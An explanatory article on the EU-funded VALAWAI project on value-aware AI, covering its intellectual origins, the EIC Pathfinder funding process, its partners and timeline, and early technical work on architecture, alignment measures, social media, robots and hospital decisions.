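# The VALAWAI project: origins, EU funding and timeline

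## The ideas about values in AI that preceded the project

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, is a European research project on AI systems that represent human values, act on them and use them to explain behaviour. Carles Sierra coordinates it from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Barcelona, which belongs to the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The European Innovation Council, the part of the EU's Horizon Europe research programme that funds high-risk technology, contributes about €3.9 million.

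Much of the thinking behind VALAWAI's two pillars is older than its EU grant. *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists these pillars as an architecture inspired by a theory of consciousness and a framework for moral decisions that draws on psychology and social brain science.

### Values, norms and the workspace theory

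A value is a principle, such as fairness or not harming others, by which people judge actions and situations. The IIIA group takes its notion of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as standards that refer to desirable goals and apply beyond any particular action. A norm is a more specific rule or expected pattern of behaviour, and it may serve a value or work against it. For example, a norm of treating emergency patients strictly in order of arrival serves equal treatment but works against preventing harm, because a patient with a heart attack may be tenth in the queue.

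Value alignment is the degree to which the behaviour of a system, or the norms that govern it, promotes given values. It is measured against a particular value, so the ward's rule can be well aligned with one value and poorly aligned with another. Value awareness, the aim in VALAWAI's name, is a stronger requirement. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines a value-aware system as one that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. A vending machine that stocks no alcohol is aligned with the value of protecting children, but it is not value-aware because nothing inside it represents that value.

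The Global Neuronal Workspace is a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. VALAWAI's researchers cite the version that Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache set out in 2011. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when one piece of information prevails over its competitors and the brain broadcasts it to all those processes at once. For example, someone chatting as she walks along a street doesn't think about her balance or footsteps. When a car horn sounds, the brain broadcasts that information to the processes that handle speech, movement and memory, so within a moment she stops talking, steps back onto the kerb and forms a memory of the horn.

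Programmers can imitate this. In VALAWAI's account of the model, low-level modules write to and read from a shared data structure, while a central supervisor deals with contradictions and selects the hypotheses that deserve more attention. AI researchers have long had a similar design, the blackboard architecture, named after the image of experts writing on one board. The original theory is about access to information and has no account of right and wrong, so VALAWAI's model adds a reflective layer for values. The project does not need its machines to feel anything. *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) ranks awareness above alignment but below consciousness, and defines awareness by access to information, a coherent internal representation and the ability to express that representation.

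### Steels and the problem of meaning

Luc Steels, the Belgian AI researcher who wrote the VALAWAI proposal, has worked in the field since the early 1970s. In an interview for DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?* he describes generative AI as "a prediction machine" that "doesn't grasp meaning". He had developed this criticism in detail some years earlier.

In *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding*, Steels (2020) describes how neural networks and related methods turn a problem into numbers and learn to predict or complete patterns. A word, for instance, becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the contexts in which the word tends to occur. Steels considers this only an indirect substitute for the word's meaning. He grants that the substitution is convenient, since a ready-made representation of meaning to learn from almost never exists, but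 he blames it for systems that break on unusual input and cannot explain their decisions.

Steels's main example is an old French classroom poster of a restaurant. Image software marks out the people in it. A human viewer also notices an empty chair with a plate, cutlery and a napkin, concludes that someone is missing, guesses that it is the mother of the child at the table, and infers from a door marked "lavabo" that she has probably gone to the washroom. Steels sorts such inferences into levels of meaning. The lowest level is lines and colours, followed by the facts of the scene, the intentions and moods of the people in it, their social relations, cultural conventions, and finally the underlying motive for the image or behaviour. For Steels, understanding means joining these levels into a coherent narrative and storing it in a "personal dynamic memory" of earlier narratives, which then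 helps with understanding the next experience.

In the opening chapter of *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI* by Blin, Morbiato and colleagues (2022), Steels pointed out that BERT, an early language model, completed both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird". He predicted that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm would cure this lack of robustness. That prediction has held up poorly, since the language models of 2026 have no trouble with such sentences. His argument holds up better as a case for designing systems that reason with concepts people use themselves, so that people can follow the reasoning and dispute it.

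He did not want a return to hand-written rules either, because he thinks symbolic AI, which applies logical inference to explicit symbols, has two old problems. Its symbols have no systematic connection to the real world, and nobody can write down all the exceptions that arise in open-ended situations. He therefore wants a hybrid of the two approaches, under the heading of human-centric AI. Several of his requirements for it reappear in VALAWAI. Human goals and values must take precedence, the system must explain itself in terms people understand, and a higher level of the system must track its decisions to catch and repair failures.

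The call for a hybrid goes back at least to the Barcelona Declaration, a code of conduct for AI that Steels presented on 8 March 2017 at a debate he had organised with Ramon López de Mántaras of IIIA. *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* (Steels and López de Mántaras, 2018) reprinted the text with a commentary. The declaration's eight points include a demand that people affected by an AI decision get an explanation they can understand and challenge. The commentary distinguishes between constraining autonomous systems through law and governance and building moral decision-making into the systems themselves. Steels and López de Mántaras thought the second approach needed much deeper exploration before anyone could use it. VALAWAI works on that approach, though the declaration contains no plan for such a project. The declaration does show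 that Steels was working with people at IIIA more than five years before VALAWAI began.

Much the same caution applies to MUHAI, an EU project on meaning and understanding in human-centric AI. According to MUHAI's website, it started in October 2020, with Rainer Malaka of the University of Bremen as coordinator and Steels as scientific coordinator. Values were a small part of the project. CORDIS's *Human-centric AI that will understand us better* lists the values that underlie people's behaviour among the meanings a system should recover, alongside causes, intentions and motives. The case studies were about social inequality and everyday know-how such as cooking. The only documented connection is DeepSync's report that VALAWAI builds on Steels's previous work on human-centric AI, which does not name MUHAI.

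Steels also names an older inspiration, the Society of Mind theory of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI and one of Steels's academic advisers. Minsky pictured the mind as a collection of interacting agents. Like the workspace theory, his theory explains intelligence by the communication between many limited processes. VALAWAI applies the idea in humanoid robots, in which separate software agents perceive, act and communicate.

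This line of work lacked a way to measure whether a rule or action serves a value. Steels's 2020 paper gives values precedence but includes no method for calculating this.

### Alignment as a formula

That calculation is the subject of Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*. The paper went online in October 2021, but Sierra and colleagues had written it for a workshop on responsible AI agents in 2019. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is then a preference between states. Someone who values equality between women and men prefers a state in which both earn the same to one in which women earn less. The authors write

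$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s') \in [-1,1]$$

for how much agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$. A positive number means that the move from $s$ to $s'$ promotes the value, a negative number means that it demotes it, and zero means indifference.

Norms enter by changing where actions lead. Without taxes, the action "receive salary" raises a person's money by the whole salary; under a norm of 20% income tax the same action leads to a different state, in which the money has risen by only 80% of it. To judge a norm $n$, one applies it to the world, follows the paths that are now possible, and averages the preference over every step:

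$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p \in paths}\ \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\,p_F[d])}{\sum_{p \in paths} length(p)}$$

Here $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step $d$ of path $p$. The numerator adds up all gains and losses for the value, and the denominator counts the steps. Any world of interesting size has too many paths to evaluate them all, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample of paths of fixed length. For simplicity, they also treat every transition as equally likely, though they admit this is untrue of real behaviour.

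An invented example shows the formula at work. Three people earn 10, 20 and 60. The norm is a 30% tax, shared out equally. The three pay 3, 6 and 18, which makes 27, and each gets 9 back, so they end with 16, 23 and 51. Let the measure of equality be the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It falls from 0.37 to 0.26. If the preference for a step is simply the fall in the index, the norm has an alignment of 0.11 with equality, against 0 for a norm of no tax. The tax promotes equality. (Apply it a second time to what the three now hold and the index drops by a further 0.08, so the average over the two-step path is a little over 0.09.)

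Another observer might take equality to mean that everybody contributes the same amount. Before the tax all three contributed nothing, but afterwards one pays 3 and another 18. By this measure the same norm works against equality, and the formula gives that result too. The formula doesn't determine which observer is right or who gets to decide.

Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that alignment in their model is subjective, because preferences belong to a particular agent. They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by exploiting the other, although both do better if they cooperate. They measure "equality" in four ways. A strict measure considers only the gap between the players' winnings, two moderate ones weigh that gap against one's own gain, and a selfish one counts only one's own gain, so it hardly measures equality. They then compare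 three norms: no tax, a progressive tax, and a flat tax of one third. Across 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds with random moves, the progressive tax ranked first under the strict measure in every setting where one player's choice was fixed. Under the selfish measure, no tax ranked first or tied for first. Under the moderate measures, the three norms mostly ranked equally.

The steeper tax is the norm that aligns best with equality, but it also removes the reward for cooperation, a side effect that the strict measure cannot capture. Two players who cooperate win 6 each and pay 3 in tax, which leaves them with the same amount as if both had defected.

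### Searching for norms

A computer that can score norms can also search for the one that scores best. Montes and Sierra (2021) did this in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* for a simulated society of 200 agents. The agents are divided into five wealth groups, and ten of them try to evade tax. Each round, the authority collects taxes, fines the evaders it catches, invests the fund at 5% and pays it back out. The adjustable numbers in the norms are a tax rate and a payout share for each group, the chance of catching an evader, and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, searched for the settings that scored highest on one value at a time.

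Equality was measured by the Gini index, rescaled so that 1 is perfect equality, and the search reached 0.95. Fairness was measured by how many evaders ended up in the poorest fifth, and the search reached 0.93. When each winning set of norms was scored on the other value, the norms for fairness scored a tolerable 0.60 on equality, but the norms for equality scored −0.28 on fairness because they let evaders finish about as rich as everyone else, and some of them richer.

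The norms that scored best on fairness tax the two richest groups at 72% and 66%, since undetected evaders tend to rise into them. Law-abiding citizens grow poorer along with the evaders, which many people would hesitate to call fair, but the measure included nothing about sparing the innocent. Montes and Sierra also replaced the individual agents' preferences used in the earlier paper with a single definition, set for the whole society by an outside examiner such as a tax authority. They present this as a feature of the example, not of the method. It simplifies the optimisation, but it leaves the contested choice of definition to an official.

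Their other tool measures how much each norm contributes to the result. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits a member of a team with the average improvement it brings to every possible combination of the others. Tax collection contributed nearly all of the improvement in equality, scoring 0.50, while each of the other norms scored 0.08 or less. Detection, redistribution and fines contributed about equally to fairness. Montes and Sierra (2022) developed the method in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, a journal article they submitted in November 2021.

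On the 26th of that month Sierra gave a talk titled *Value Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021). The IIIA group has since adopted "value engineering" as its name for building value-aware systems. The continuity between earlier ideas and the project is better documented for this group than for Steels. In a paper that acknowledges VALAWAI's funding, Osman presents the alignment formula and the search for norms as the initial work on which the group's later research builds. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, part of that later research, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) sought to correct earlier approaches, which they said had treated values as labels on actions or states instead of making them part of an agent's reasoning.

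By then, Steels had contributed *Conceptual Foundations of Human-Centric AI* (2021) to a volume that Sierra co-edited, the lecture notes of an AI course held in Berlin in October 2021. They started from very different places. Steels begins with one mind trying to make sense of a scene, and treats values as among the motives that explain why people act as they do. The IIIA researchers begin with a population under rules and ask which rules lead to better states, by a measure that somebody has supplied. The agents in their tax society pay or evade taxes without reasoning about the norms. A system built on Steels's plan might understand why a nurse breaks a rule for a frightened patient but have no number to assign to it, while the IIIA formula would produce a number without taking the nurse's reasons into account.

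## The 2021 call, the proposal and the grant

In 2021, Steels and Sierra's group at IIIA combined their two approaches in a grant application to Awareness Inside, a competition for research on awareness in artificial systems. The organisers chose the winners partly by how well the projects complemented one another.

### How a Pathfinder Challenge works

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027. The European Innovation Council (EIC) had a pilot phase under the previous programme and got its first regular budget in 2021. The European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2021) has three main funding schemes. Pathfinder funds research up to a proof of principle, Transition funds testing the result in a particular application and drawing up a business plan, and Accelerator helps companies bring it to market.

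Part of the Pathfinder money is open to any subject. The rest goes to Pathfinder Challenges, each on a theme that the EIC sets in advance. The five Challenges in 2021 shared €132 million. They covered awareness in artificial systems, tools for measuring and stimulating brain tissue, cell and gene therapy, green hydrogen, and engineered living materials. Applicants could ask for up to €4 million, or more if they could justify it, and the grant covered all eligible costs.

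Expert evaluators, working separately, first mark each proposal out of 5 on three criteria. Excellence makes up 60% of the total, while impact and implementation (the team, the work plan and the use of resources) make up 20% each. A proposal is rejected if it scores below 4 for excellence, 3.5 for impact or 3 for implementation.

Proposals that pass go to a committee of evaluators and EIC programme managers, who each look after a Challenge. The EIC wants a portfolio of projects that try different routes to the same goal, so the committee sorts the proposals into categories, such as competing technologies or levels of risk, and picks the highest scorers in each. If there were money for two projects, and two proposals for aware robots had scored 4.7 and 4.6 and one for an aware building 4.2, a simple ranking would fund both robots, but the committee could fund the higher-scoring robot and the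 building. A grant of this kind therefore means that a proposal was good and fitted the portfolio, not necessarily that it was one of the highest scorers overall.

In return, winners have to take part in joint activities with the other projects in their portfolio, and independent experts help the EIC review their progress against milestones. If a project misses its milestones or loses its relevance, the EIC can suspend or terminate it. The EIC can also ask for changes to a project's work when the portfolio's goals change.

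### What the EIC wanted and what VALAWAI offered

In its call for the Pathfinder challenge Awareness Inside, the European Innovation Council (EIC) conceded that decades of work on machine awareness had made slow progress because researchers could not agree on what being aware means. Most accounts concern the individual human mind, which makes awareness hard to measure in anything else. The EIC was also concerned that people might refuse to trust a robot or a chatbot as a partner if they could not credit it with some awareness and true understanding.

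Applicants had to address three outcomes: developing a concept of awareness that applies to systems other than humans, demonstrating that such awareness makes a technology better, and defining a general approach to engineering it. VALAWAI's objective, as published on CORDIS, addresses these with two scientific pillars, three use cases and a toolbox, respectively.

VALAWAI's concept is narrower than awareness in general. The partners wanted AI with a component that performs the function of human moral consciousness. It would acquire and maintain a value system, use it to judge whether an action is morally acceptable, and consider its users' value systems to understand why they act as they do. The workspace architecture supplies the awareness, and the framework for moral decisions supplies the values. In the slide set *VALAWAI*, Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025) match the pillars to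 levels of consciousness from neuroscience. Processing is unconscious at level C0, information becomes available to the whole system at C1, and the system monitors itself at C2. They assign the architecture to C0 and C1 and the moral framework to C2, presumably because a system has to observe its own conduct before it can judge it.

Both pillars rest on research about humans, although the competition was meant to move away from the human case. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by researchers from all the winning projects, addresses this problem by defining awareness without reference to a brain. In VALAWAI's sense, a system is aware if it builds representations of what matters in a situation and can use them to reason about what to do and to explain its choice. The paper gives the example of a team of firefighters who form a picture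 of the building, the people inside and the burning materials, decide on that basis, and can later justify the decision. A machine could in principle do the same with the values and norms that bear on a situation.

The EIC also wanted to know how to recognise or measure awareness. VALAWAI's published objective contains no measure, but CORDIS lists a paper on quantitative measures among the project's deliverables, the reports and software it must submit to the funder.

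To demonstrate the value of awareness, applicants had to aim for a proof of principle or a laboratory prototype that was clearly better in some respect, such as performance, flexibility, reliability or user experience. The EIC's suggestions included safer robots, chatbots, and decision support in surgery or epidemiology. VALAWAI's use cases are close to these. On social media, the partners wanted to tackle disinformation, polarisation and the encouragement of immoral behaviour. They were concerned that social robots designed to influence people for the better can also manipulate and deceive them. In hospitals, they wanted to check that medical decisions agree with the relevant values.

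Three such different applications are a good test of whether one architecture is general, although each could have been its own project, as DeepSync remarks. The plan is weaker on proving that awareness improves a robot, which requires comparing an aware robot with a similar one that lacks awareness. The partners' stated objective is to demonstrate the "utility" of value-aware AI, which is easier to show, since a tool can be useful for reasons unrelated to awareness.

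The toolbox is the part that most closely matches the EIC's call, which also used the word "toolbox". Della Santina and colleagues describe it as a set of components for representing values and norms and linking them to concrete situations and decisions. Developers could use it to warn people who break a norm, help a group coordinate its norms, explain behaviour, or check whether a norm serves a value. The IIIA group had already worked out how to calculate the last of these. The same architecture is supposed to work for awareness of things other than values.

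Besides software, the EIC wanted an account of the limits of awareness engineering and its ethical and regulatory requirements, and it expected the winners to contribute to the public debate on these matters. According to CORDIS, VALAWAI's partners intended to build ethics into the technology itself rather than propose new guidelines or regulations, because others were already putting considerable effort into those. Steels and López de Mántaras had considered this approach unready for use a few years before.

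### The author and the partners

DeepSync credits Steels with bringing the partners together and writing the proposal. He recalls that finding partners was "actually easy" and says the real difficulty is the bureaucracy, since documents, negotiations and evaluations take up most of his time. CSIC is the coordinator, and the European Innovation Council lists Sierra as the contact. This is compatible with DeepSync's account because, under the EIC's rules, the coordinating organisation submits the proposal for the whole consortium, whoever wrote it.

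Steels also complains that AI moves so fast that a proposal can be obsolete before the money arrives. VALAWAI's proposal is a fair example. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after the deadline for proposals, and the project's objective in CORDIS does not mention language models.

VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements*, a page on the project's website, has six partners with these roles:

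- CSIC, through IIIA, coordinates the project and works on the medical use case and the toolbox.
- The Hospital del Mar Research Institute in Barcelona works on the medical use case, contributes to a model of moral cognition for AI, and carries out behavioural and neuroscience studies.
- The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) develops experiments on how people behave with robots.
- Ghent University also works on social robots.
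- Sony Europe leads the social media use case. It also defines the measures for value-aware AI, looks for signs of moral values in posts, and is creating a plug-in for monitoring social media.
- Studio Stelluti, in Brussels, publicises the findings and explores how others could exploit them.

It is unclear when Studio Stelluti joined. The Hospital del Mar Research Institute's award announcement, *European Support for Validating Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values* (2022), includes every other organisation on this list but not the studio. It also includes the hospital itself, whose innovation directorate takes part alongside the institute's researchers. The studio appears by February 2024, when Della Santina and colleagues give it as Steels's affiliation. It may have been in the original proposal, and the institute may have left it out of the announcement because it was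 a small partner with no research role. That would explain in what capacity Steels took part, but he could equally have had another affiliation in 2021 and brought the studio in later.

### From the deadline to the start

The call opened on 15 June 2021, when EISMEA, the EU agency that runs the EIC's programmes, published *The Pathfinder Challenge calls worth €132 million are open* (2021). Applicants had until 5 p.m. on 27 October to submit a proposal, and its main part could be no longer than 25 pages. The Commission expected to tell them the result after about five months and to sign the grant agreements after about eight. The Hospital del Mar Research Institute announced VALAWAI's success on 19 April 2022, a little under six months after the deadline.

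Engineers Ireland reported at the time that 39 of 403 eligible proposals had won funding across the five Challenges, for up to €145 million in all. That was €13 million more than the budget in the work programme. Horizonte Europa, the Spanish portal for the EU programme, has since put the total at 42 projects and €146.9 million, so the EIC apparently added a few after the first announcement. By that count, about one proposal in ten succeeded, compared with 7% in the open Pathfinder competition that year.

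The original list of winners, the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, includes the sum that the EIC recommended for each project. Added up, they come to between €28 million and €30 million for every Challenge, so the EIC kept to its plan of roughly equal shares. Awareness Inside had eight winners, with €29.4 million in all. (The European Innovation Council's *Awareness inside*, a later summary of the portfolio, has a total budget of €27 million and no explanation of the difference.)

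VALAWAI's recommended share was €3,927,059, just under the usual ceiling, and the final grant was €3,926,432.26. Nearly €950,000 of the grant, almost a quarter, was for Hospital del Mar and its research institute. About €3 million over four years was left for the coordinator and everyone else, including the teams responsible for two of the three use cases.

When Engineers Ireland reported the results, the winning projects were due to start in July 2022, but the EIC's portfolio summary gives an October start. According to CORDIS, VALAWAI's second reporting period began on 1 October 2023, which fits a start on 1 October 2022 and a first period of one year. The list of winners gives the project 48 months, so it was due to end on 30 September 2026. The exact start and end dates are inferred from these records.

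### The other seven projects

The committee chose a varied group of projects. The table is based on the list of winners and the joint paper by Della Santina and colleagues, in which each project's team explains its idea of awareness.

| Project and first coordinator | Application | Idea of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| ASTOUND (Indeep AI, Spain) | A chatbot | An internal model of one's own attention, which helps to predict where one's own and other people's attention will go next |
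| CAVAA (Radboud University, Netherlands) | Robots, computer games and a health coach | The sharpness with which one experiences a scene that the mind builds from perception, memory and inference, including things it cannot observe |
| EMERGE (University of Pisa, Italy) | Robot swarms and modular soft robots | A property of groups, which emerges when simple agents without a common language work together |
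| METATOOL (Technical University of Madrid, Spain) | Robots that invent tools | Understanding one's own sensory information in real time, and monitoring one's own uncertainty |
| SUST(AI)N (Aalto University, Finland) | Smart buildings | Self-monitoring by a network of devices that reason together |
| SymAware (Newcastle University, UK) | Drones and self-driving vehicles | Knowledge of the current situation, the intentions of others, the uncertainties and the risks |
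| SYMBIOTIK (University of Luxembourg) | Data displays that adapt to their users | A latent property of any properly organised system, with a strong social side |

These ideas are hard to reconcile. As Della Santina and colleagues point out, the researchers in ASTOUND treat awareness as almost the same thing as consciousness, while those in EMERGE contrast the two. VALAWAI's idea is closest to SymAware's. In both, an aware system has a usable picture of its situation, and VALAWAI adds values and norms to that picture. CAVAA's researchers also include norms among the invisible things an aware agent must deal with, but VALAWAI is the only one of the eight projects built around moral values. That may have helped it with a committee looking for variety, but it is impossible to tell because the list of winners contains no scores.

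DeepSync reports that Steels also oversees communication across the portfolio. The European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* mentions several joint activities, including a special session at the ICAART 2024 conference on agents and AI and a gathering of artists and scientists at the Venice Biennale. A shared definition of awareness has been harder to achieve. More than a year after the start, Della Santina and colleagues offered their paper as a step towards a common language. Without one, a measure of awareness that suits a robot swarm may be meaningless for a chatbot or a hospital protocol. The EIC had wanted a concept that would work across different kinds of system.

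## October 2022 to March 2025: the architecture and the three applications

VALAWAI's first reporting period ran to September 2023 and its second to March 2025. The partners had set five objectives: to build the architecture, develop a framework for value-aware decisions, show that the architecture works in three domains, show that value-aware AI can reduce the harmful effects of existing AI, and release a toolbox.

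The public report for the second period, on CORDIS, is an unreliable source for dates. It covers October 2023 to March 2025, but it places the robot work in "the first year" and describes the use cases as still being set up. The consortium may have carried text over from its previous report. The dates of individual papers and events are more reliable.

VALE, a workshop on value engineering, first took place in 2023 at ECAI, the European conference on AI, and Osman and Steels edited its proceedings. On 24–26 February 2024, the ICAART conference in Rome included the special session on Awareness Inside, and CORDIS lists five VALAWAI papers in its proceedings. The joint paper by the eight sister projects came out that month. The organisers planned the next VALE workshop for October 2024 (VALE 2024, 2024).

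### The three layers

The Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW) is VALAWAI's extension of the workspace theory of consciousness. Its bottom layer, C0, contains modules that each do one job, such as recognising a face, finding the topic of a text or detecting an emotion. They run in parallel and have no access to one another's inner workings. According to *Neural Models*, part of VALAWAI's technical documentation, events outside or inside the system can trigger a module, and expectations from higher layers can influence it. Other C0 modules carry out actions. The developers reuse existing modules where they can, many from the AI on Demand platform, and otherwise write new ones.

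The modules feed their results to the workspace, C1, where the results compete. One module might classify a post as a joke and another as a threat. The workspace settles on one coherent account of the situation and what to do about it, and broadcasts it to the modules. In the theory, the corresponding moment in the brain is called "ignition", when the neurons that code for the winning content suddenly fire together and the other workspace neurons fall silent.

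Programmers can let the modules reach agreement without a central supervisor, but VALAWAI's developers have built a centralised version, in which all messages between layers pass through a component called the Master of VALAWAI. Passing on messages is probably the easier half of what a workspace does, and the C1 components still have to weigh the evidence and decide.

The reflective layer, C2, monitors C1, deliberates about what it finds, and feeds its conclusion back. The design follows research on human moral judgement, which combines quick intuition with slower reasoning. C0 and C1 correspond to intuition, and C2 to reasoning. The developers also include "value judgment" among the possible C0 modules, so values can enter through both intuition and reasoning.

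VALAWAI's *Social robots* includes a scenario about discretion, in which a home robot must decide what it may tell and to whom. Suppose a neighbour asks where Ana is, and the robot has information that she is at a clinic. C0 modules recognise the neighbour and transcribe the question. C1 combines their outputs and selects the obvious action, a truthful answer. C2 detects that this would reveal something private and returns an objection, so C1 selects "She's out this afternoon" instead.

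VALAWAI's *C2* describes components of the reflective layer that come straight from the IIIA group's earlier work. One calculates how well a set of norms aligns with a value, and another uses the Shapley value to calculate how much each norm contributes to that alignment. Both assess sets of norms, but the robot in the example has to judge a single sentence, so somebody would first have to write norms about what the robot may disclose.

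### How much do the parts use one another?

The EIC had wanted a way to measure awareness. In *Notes on Measures for Information Access in Neuroscience and AI Systems*, a paper from the Rome conference, Prevedello, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues narrow the question to whether information inside a system is available for reasoning, action and speech. They distinguish where information can flow, which an engineer can see from the design, from where a component uses the information it receives. They propose measuring that use with conditional mutual information.

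Let $X$ be a component's output, $Y$ the signal it gets from one module and $Z$ the signal it gets from another. Entropy, written $H$, is the uncertainty in a variable, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) - H(Z) - H(X,Y,Z)$$

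Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are two separate coin tosses. If the component copies $Y$, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit, since all of the component's output comes from $Y$. If it copies $Z$, the result is 1 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 0. But if both modules report the same toss, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, even if the component reads only $Y$. A zero can therefore mean either that a component ignores a signal or that the signal is redundant. In a hospital, two modules that detect the same danger would score zero against each other, though many engineers would want that backup.

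Prevedello and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated recommender for tweets. One module estimates a tweet's topics, another estimates the moral values it expresses, and a scorer compares both with a user's preferences. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how much the moral match counts. They ran 171,067 tweets through the system and calculated the measure in batches of 1,000. The measure was zero when $\lambda$ was zero, rose with $\lambda$, and fell when they added noise to the moral signal. With little noise, it was higher for users with extreme moral preferences than for those with even ones.

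This is a sound check of the measure, because the researchers set the true strength of the connection themselves and the measure tracked it. It is weaker as a test of awareness. The measure peaked at $\lambda = 1$, where the recommender ignores the topic altogether, a design that Prevedello and colleagues call "quite unreasonable". They suggest 0.5 or 0.7, which reduces integration only slightly. A designer therefore still needs another standard for how much integration is good. The measure also applies to any information, so a high score for a moral signal shows that the system uses the signal, but not whether it uses it well.

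The same researchers also suggest tracing which components a single input activates. An input that keeps passing back and forth between the same few components might indicate an internal conflict. This method only works for systems whose components switch on and off unpredictably. It does not work for an ordinary feed-forward neural network because every layer is active for every input.

### Moral language and opinion groups

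The social media team at Sony began with the Italian debate on immigration. In *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media* (2024), Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues collected 175,938 tweets posted from 2018 to 2022 by 516 accounts of news outlets, parties and politicians, along with nearly 1.7 million retweets. The 37 political accounts made up 7% of the accounts but attracted 58% of the retweets.

The list of values came from Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists developed around five pairs of opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A language model trained on Italian tweets labelled each tweet with the pair it mainly expressed, or with none. The model did not distinguish between the opposites in a pair, so a plea to care for refugees and a warning that migrants cause harm could get the same label.

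The researchers then connected any two accounts that the same people retweeted, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters. When they included all the tweets, the accounts formed two political blocs and a minority of unaligned news sources. When they kept only tweets that expressed a moral value, the far left separated from the left, and the Five Star Movement separated from the right. In the groups' moral vocabulary, care and harm mattered little on the right, and loyalty and authority mattered little on the left and in the centre.

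Brugnoli and colleagues conclude that moral language gives a more accurate picture of Italian politics. To test whether the finer clusters really fit inside the broader ones, they checked the overlap against 10,000 random reshufflings. But they did not compare the moral tweets with a random sample of the same size. A sparser network may break into more clusters whatever the tweets are about, so it is hard to know how much of the extra detail comes from morality. Their conclusion that the finer map is more realistic also relies on labels they gave the clusters afterwards.

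In the period report, the consortium expects this result to help recommend posts from the other side that are close to a user's moral profile. The study also suggests that this will be difficult, because if each camp has its own moral profile, the closest posts will mostly come from the user's own camp. By February 2025, the team had a prototype of a website that reports on the state of a public debate, according to the project talk by Prevedello and colleagues. The plug-in for showing users these recommendations was still future work, as were experiments on its effects.

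### A robot that can see the room

*I Was Blind but Now I See* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023), from Ghent University, describes a program that lets a Furhat, a talking robot head, use what it sees in conversation. The program sends GPT-4 a camera image every five seconds along with the dialogue. Images make the prompt long and slow to process, so once it contains four, the program replaces up to three consecutive ones with a short written summary and leaves the dialogue intact. Abbo and Belpaeme instructed the model to play a friendly child, which made it add fewer disclaimers.

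Abbo and Belpaeme describe six sessions in a lab and several rooms of a home. In the lab, the robot advised against working late, apparently because the windows were dark. When asked for help with "this" in front of a coffee machine, it explained how to use the machine. It asked someone in a bright rain jacket about the weather. It recognised that a person lying on a bathroom floor was in trouble and offered advice, though in an incongruously calm voice. When something blocked the camera, it suggested turning on the lights.

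These are demonstrations, and Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that a rigorous evaluation is still needed to establish whether people find the conversations engaging. Replies took about a second in the morning but up to seven seconds from around noon, which they attribute to busy servers. The robot remembered nothing from earlier sessions and could lose track of a goal. In informal trials, when images were sent only as the user spoke, the replies focused too much on the picture.

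The system also has no representation of values. It must detect a person on the floor before it can act on the value of preventing harm, but any tendency to help that person came from GPT-4's training. Abbo and Belpaeme later addressed the project's subject more directly in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, a paper in the proceedings of the second VALE workshop.

### Four principles at Hospital del Mar

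The medical team chose a protocol in which values conflict openly. Hospital del Mar's NIT scale sets how intensively to treat a patient, from level 1 (no limits) to level 5 (comfort care only). Doctors agree the level with the patient or a representative. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024), the team proposed a tool that would show a doctor which values an action promotes or demotes and leave the decision to the doctor.

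Much of the necessary information was on paper or in the doctors' heads, so the team began to compile cases. In one case, a 73-year-old patient with less than six months to live was at level 4, which is for symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter for comfort. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good) and quality of life, but worked against non-maleficence (avoiding harm), justice and cost efficiency. Inserting the catheter went beyond level 4, and they thought the patient should have been at level 3.

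To calculate such judgements, the team treats beneficence and non-maleficence as matters of consequences. If $c_i$ is a measure of the patient's condition before the action and $c_i'$ the same measure afterwards, the simplest formula for a value $V$ adds up the improvements:

$$f_V = \sum_i (c_i - c_i')$$

Lower numbers are better here. If a treatment reduces discomfort from 3 to 1 but raises frailty from 2 to 3, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the treatment promotes the value. This calculation treats a point of discomfort as equal to a point of frailty, and doctors might well disagree with that.

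Autonomy depends on the duties to inform patients, respect their wishes and not pressure them. The team scores each duty 1 if the staff fulfilled it and 0 if they did not. Justice was hard to define because it requires comparing a patient's treatment with that of others.

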